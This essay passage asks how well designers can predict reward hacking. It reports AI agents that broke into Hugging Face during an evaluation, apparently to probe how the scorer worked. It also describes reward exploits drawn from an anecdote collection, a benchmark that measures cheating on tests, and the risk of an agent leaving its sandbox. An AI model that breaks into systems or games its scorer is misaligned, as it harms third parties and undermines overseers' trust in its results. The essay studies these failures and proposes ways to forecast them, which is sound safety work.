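In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of their behaviour. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

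Amodei and colleagues had warned that an agent with enough freedom could tamper with its reward, because something in the real world always computes it, even when the reward is as abstract as the score in a board game. METR's finding concerns an attempt to understand a scorer, which is milder than tampering but broadly consistent with the warning.

A forecaster would have been less likely to predict the agents' aim correctly. Someone told that agents would break into another company's systems during a test would probably have guessed that they wanted the answers, since leaving answers within reach is one of the standard flaws that Wang and colleagues' auditing program checks for. A designer who acted on that guess might have secured the answers better, but agents that wanted to know how the scorer worked would have had just as much reason to break in.

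METR is right to word its account cautiously, because an agent's motive is harder to establish than its actions. The break-in also happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't by itself show that training had rewarded an interest in scorers. Deng and colleagues cite the incident to argue that designers can't assume they will fix every loophole in advance. They don't mention any forecast of the incident.

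### What collections of surprises leave out

Dharna and colleagues were looking for surprises when they collected the 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way*, so the collection doesn't show that designers rarely foresee failures. Sixteen of the accounts are new and come directly from the scientists involved, while the rest come from interviews, publications and other public descriptions. The collection focuses on behaviour that emerged while people were trying to do something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of bad behaviour.

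Collections of surprising failures don't show how often designers predict failures, because designers have no story to submit about a failure they foresaw and prevented. Suppose one team foresees and blocks 90 out of 100 exploits, while another foresees only 10. Ten surprises collected from each team would look the same, since nobody predicted any of them. Such a collection would also omit false alarms, such as when a designer spends a month guarding against an exploit that training would never have found.

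Famous warnings benefit from a similar selection effect. People still cite the 2016 paper partly because so much of it came true, and they have little reason to look for a list of dangers from the same year that never materialised.

The accounts are still good evidence that the researchers were surprised. Hindsight bias tends to make people believe they expected what happened, so those who admit they didn't are probably telling the truth, although a request for surprising stories may encourage them to exaggerate a little.

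Two of the accounts include a specific expectation that turned out to be wrong. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn used a program to design experiments that entangle photons, the particles of light. He gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible shared states, and assumed the most complex result would have 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found one with ten, using an arrangement in which either crystal could have produced all the photons. In the second case, Sumeet Batra and colleagues were collecting different ways for a simulated humanoid to walk, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that contact time could not be near zero for both feet. Once they removed the rule that ended a run when the humanoid fell, it dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips.

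Krenn and Batra's team each ruled something out because they hadn't thought of the option that made it possible. But these are also the predictions most likely to end up in a collection of anecdotes, because a single surprise refutes a claim that something is impossible, and the many such claims that hold up don't make good stories.

The stories are more useful for showing what a forecaster would have needed to know. Researchers once trained a neural network to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were surprised that this worked at all and asked the team not to do it again. They knew it was a bad idea, and no human engineer would have done it, but nobody had put that knowledge into the reward. Someone who had asked a physicist what would happen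 if the controller used each coil might well have found the problem.

### A record that would give a success rate

To find out how often designers foresee failures, someone would have to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. A company could include every reward it trains on over six months. For each one, the designers would write down all four predictions before training started: a probability that the proxy will fail, a kind of failure from a fixed list, any exact behaviours they expect, and the range of training steps in which they expect the failure to begin.

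After training, people who hadn't seen the forecasts would search the systems for exploits. They would have to search just as hard when everyone had trusted the reward, or the record would miss unexpected failures.

The scoring also has to penalise false alarms. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions, so a forecaster could look wise by predicting failure every time. A standard way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average of

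(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of failure and o is 1 if the failure happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Take the nine flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues built, of which five did harm. Someone who gave each of them a 90% chance of doing harm would score (5 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 9, or about 0.37. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. The confident pessimist does worse than a person who claims to know nothing.

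Forecasts of specific behaviours should be scored on both the share of predictions that came true and the share of failures that were predicted. If a designer lists ten exploits and the examiners find four, one of which was on her list, those shares are 10% and 25%. Listing a hundred exploits could raise the second figure but would probably lower the first.

Deng and colleagues scored their forecasts of onset against held-out training runs and reported the average error over all eight recipes, good and bad. Lyu and colleagues likewise counted every run in which a policy learned to exploit its judge. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A model can pass all the tests only by breaking a rule, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat without anyone having to judge individual answers.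 But these studies all concern exploits that the researchers already knew how to recognise, so they provide little evidence about how often a designer would think of the right exploit without help.

The most awkward problem is that preventing a predicted failure makes the prediction hard to check. If a designer predicts that the robot will tip over the bin and bolts the bin down, nobody learns whether she was right unless they train another robot with a loose bin. A company could run this kind of test for a random sample of its repairs, using small models in a sandbox, but a small model may miss an exploit that the full-sized one would find. Testing the full-sized model would give a better answer, but it would mean deliberately training a capable system on a reward that somebody expects it to hack. That is easy to justify for a robot in a simulated living room, but much harder for an agent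 that might get out of its sandbox.
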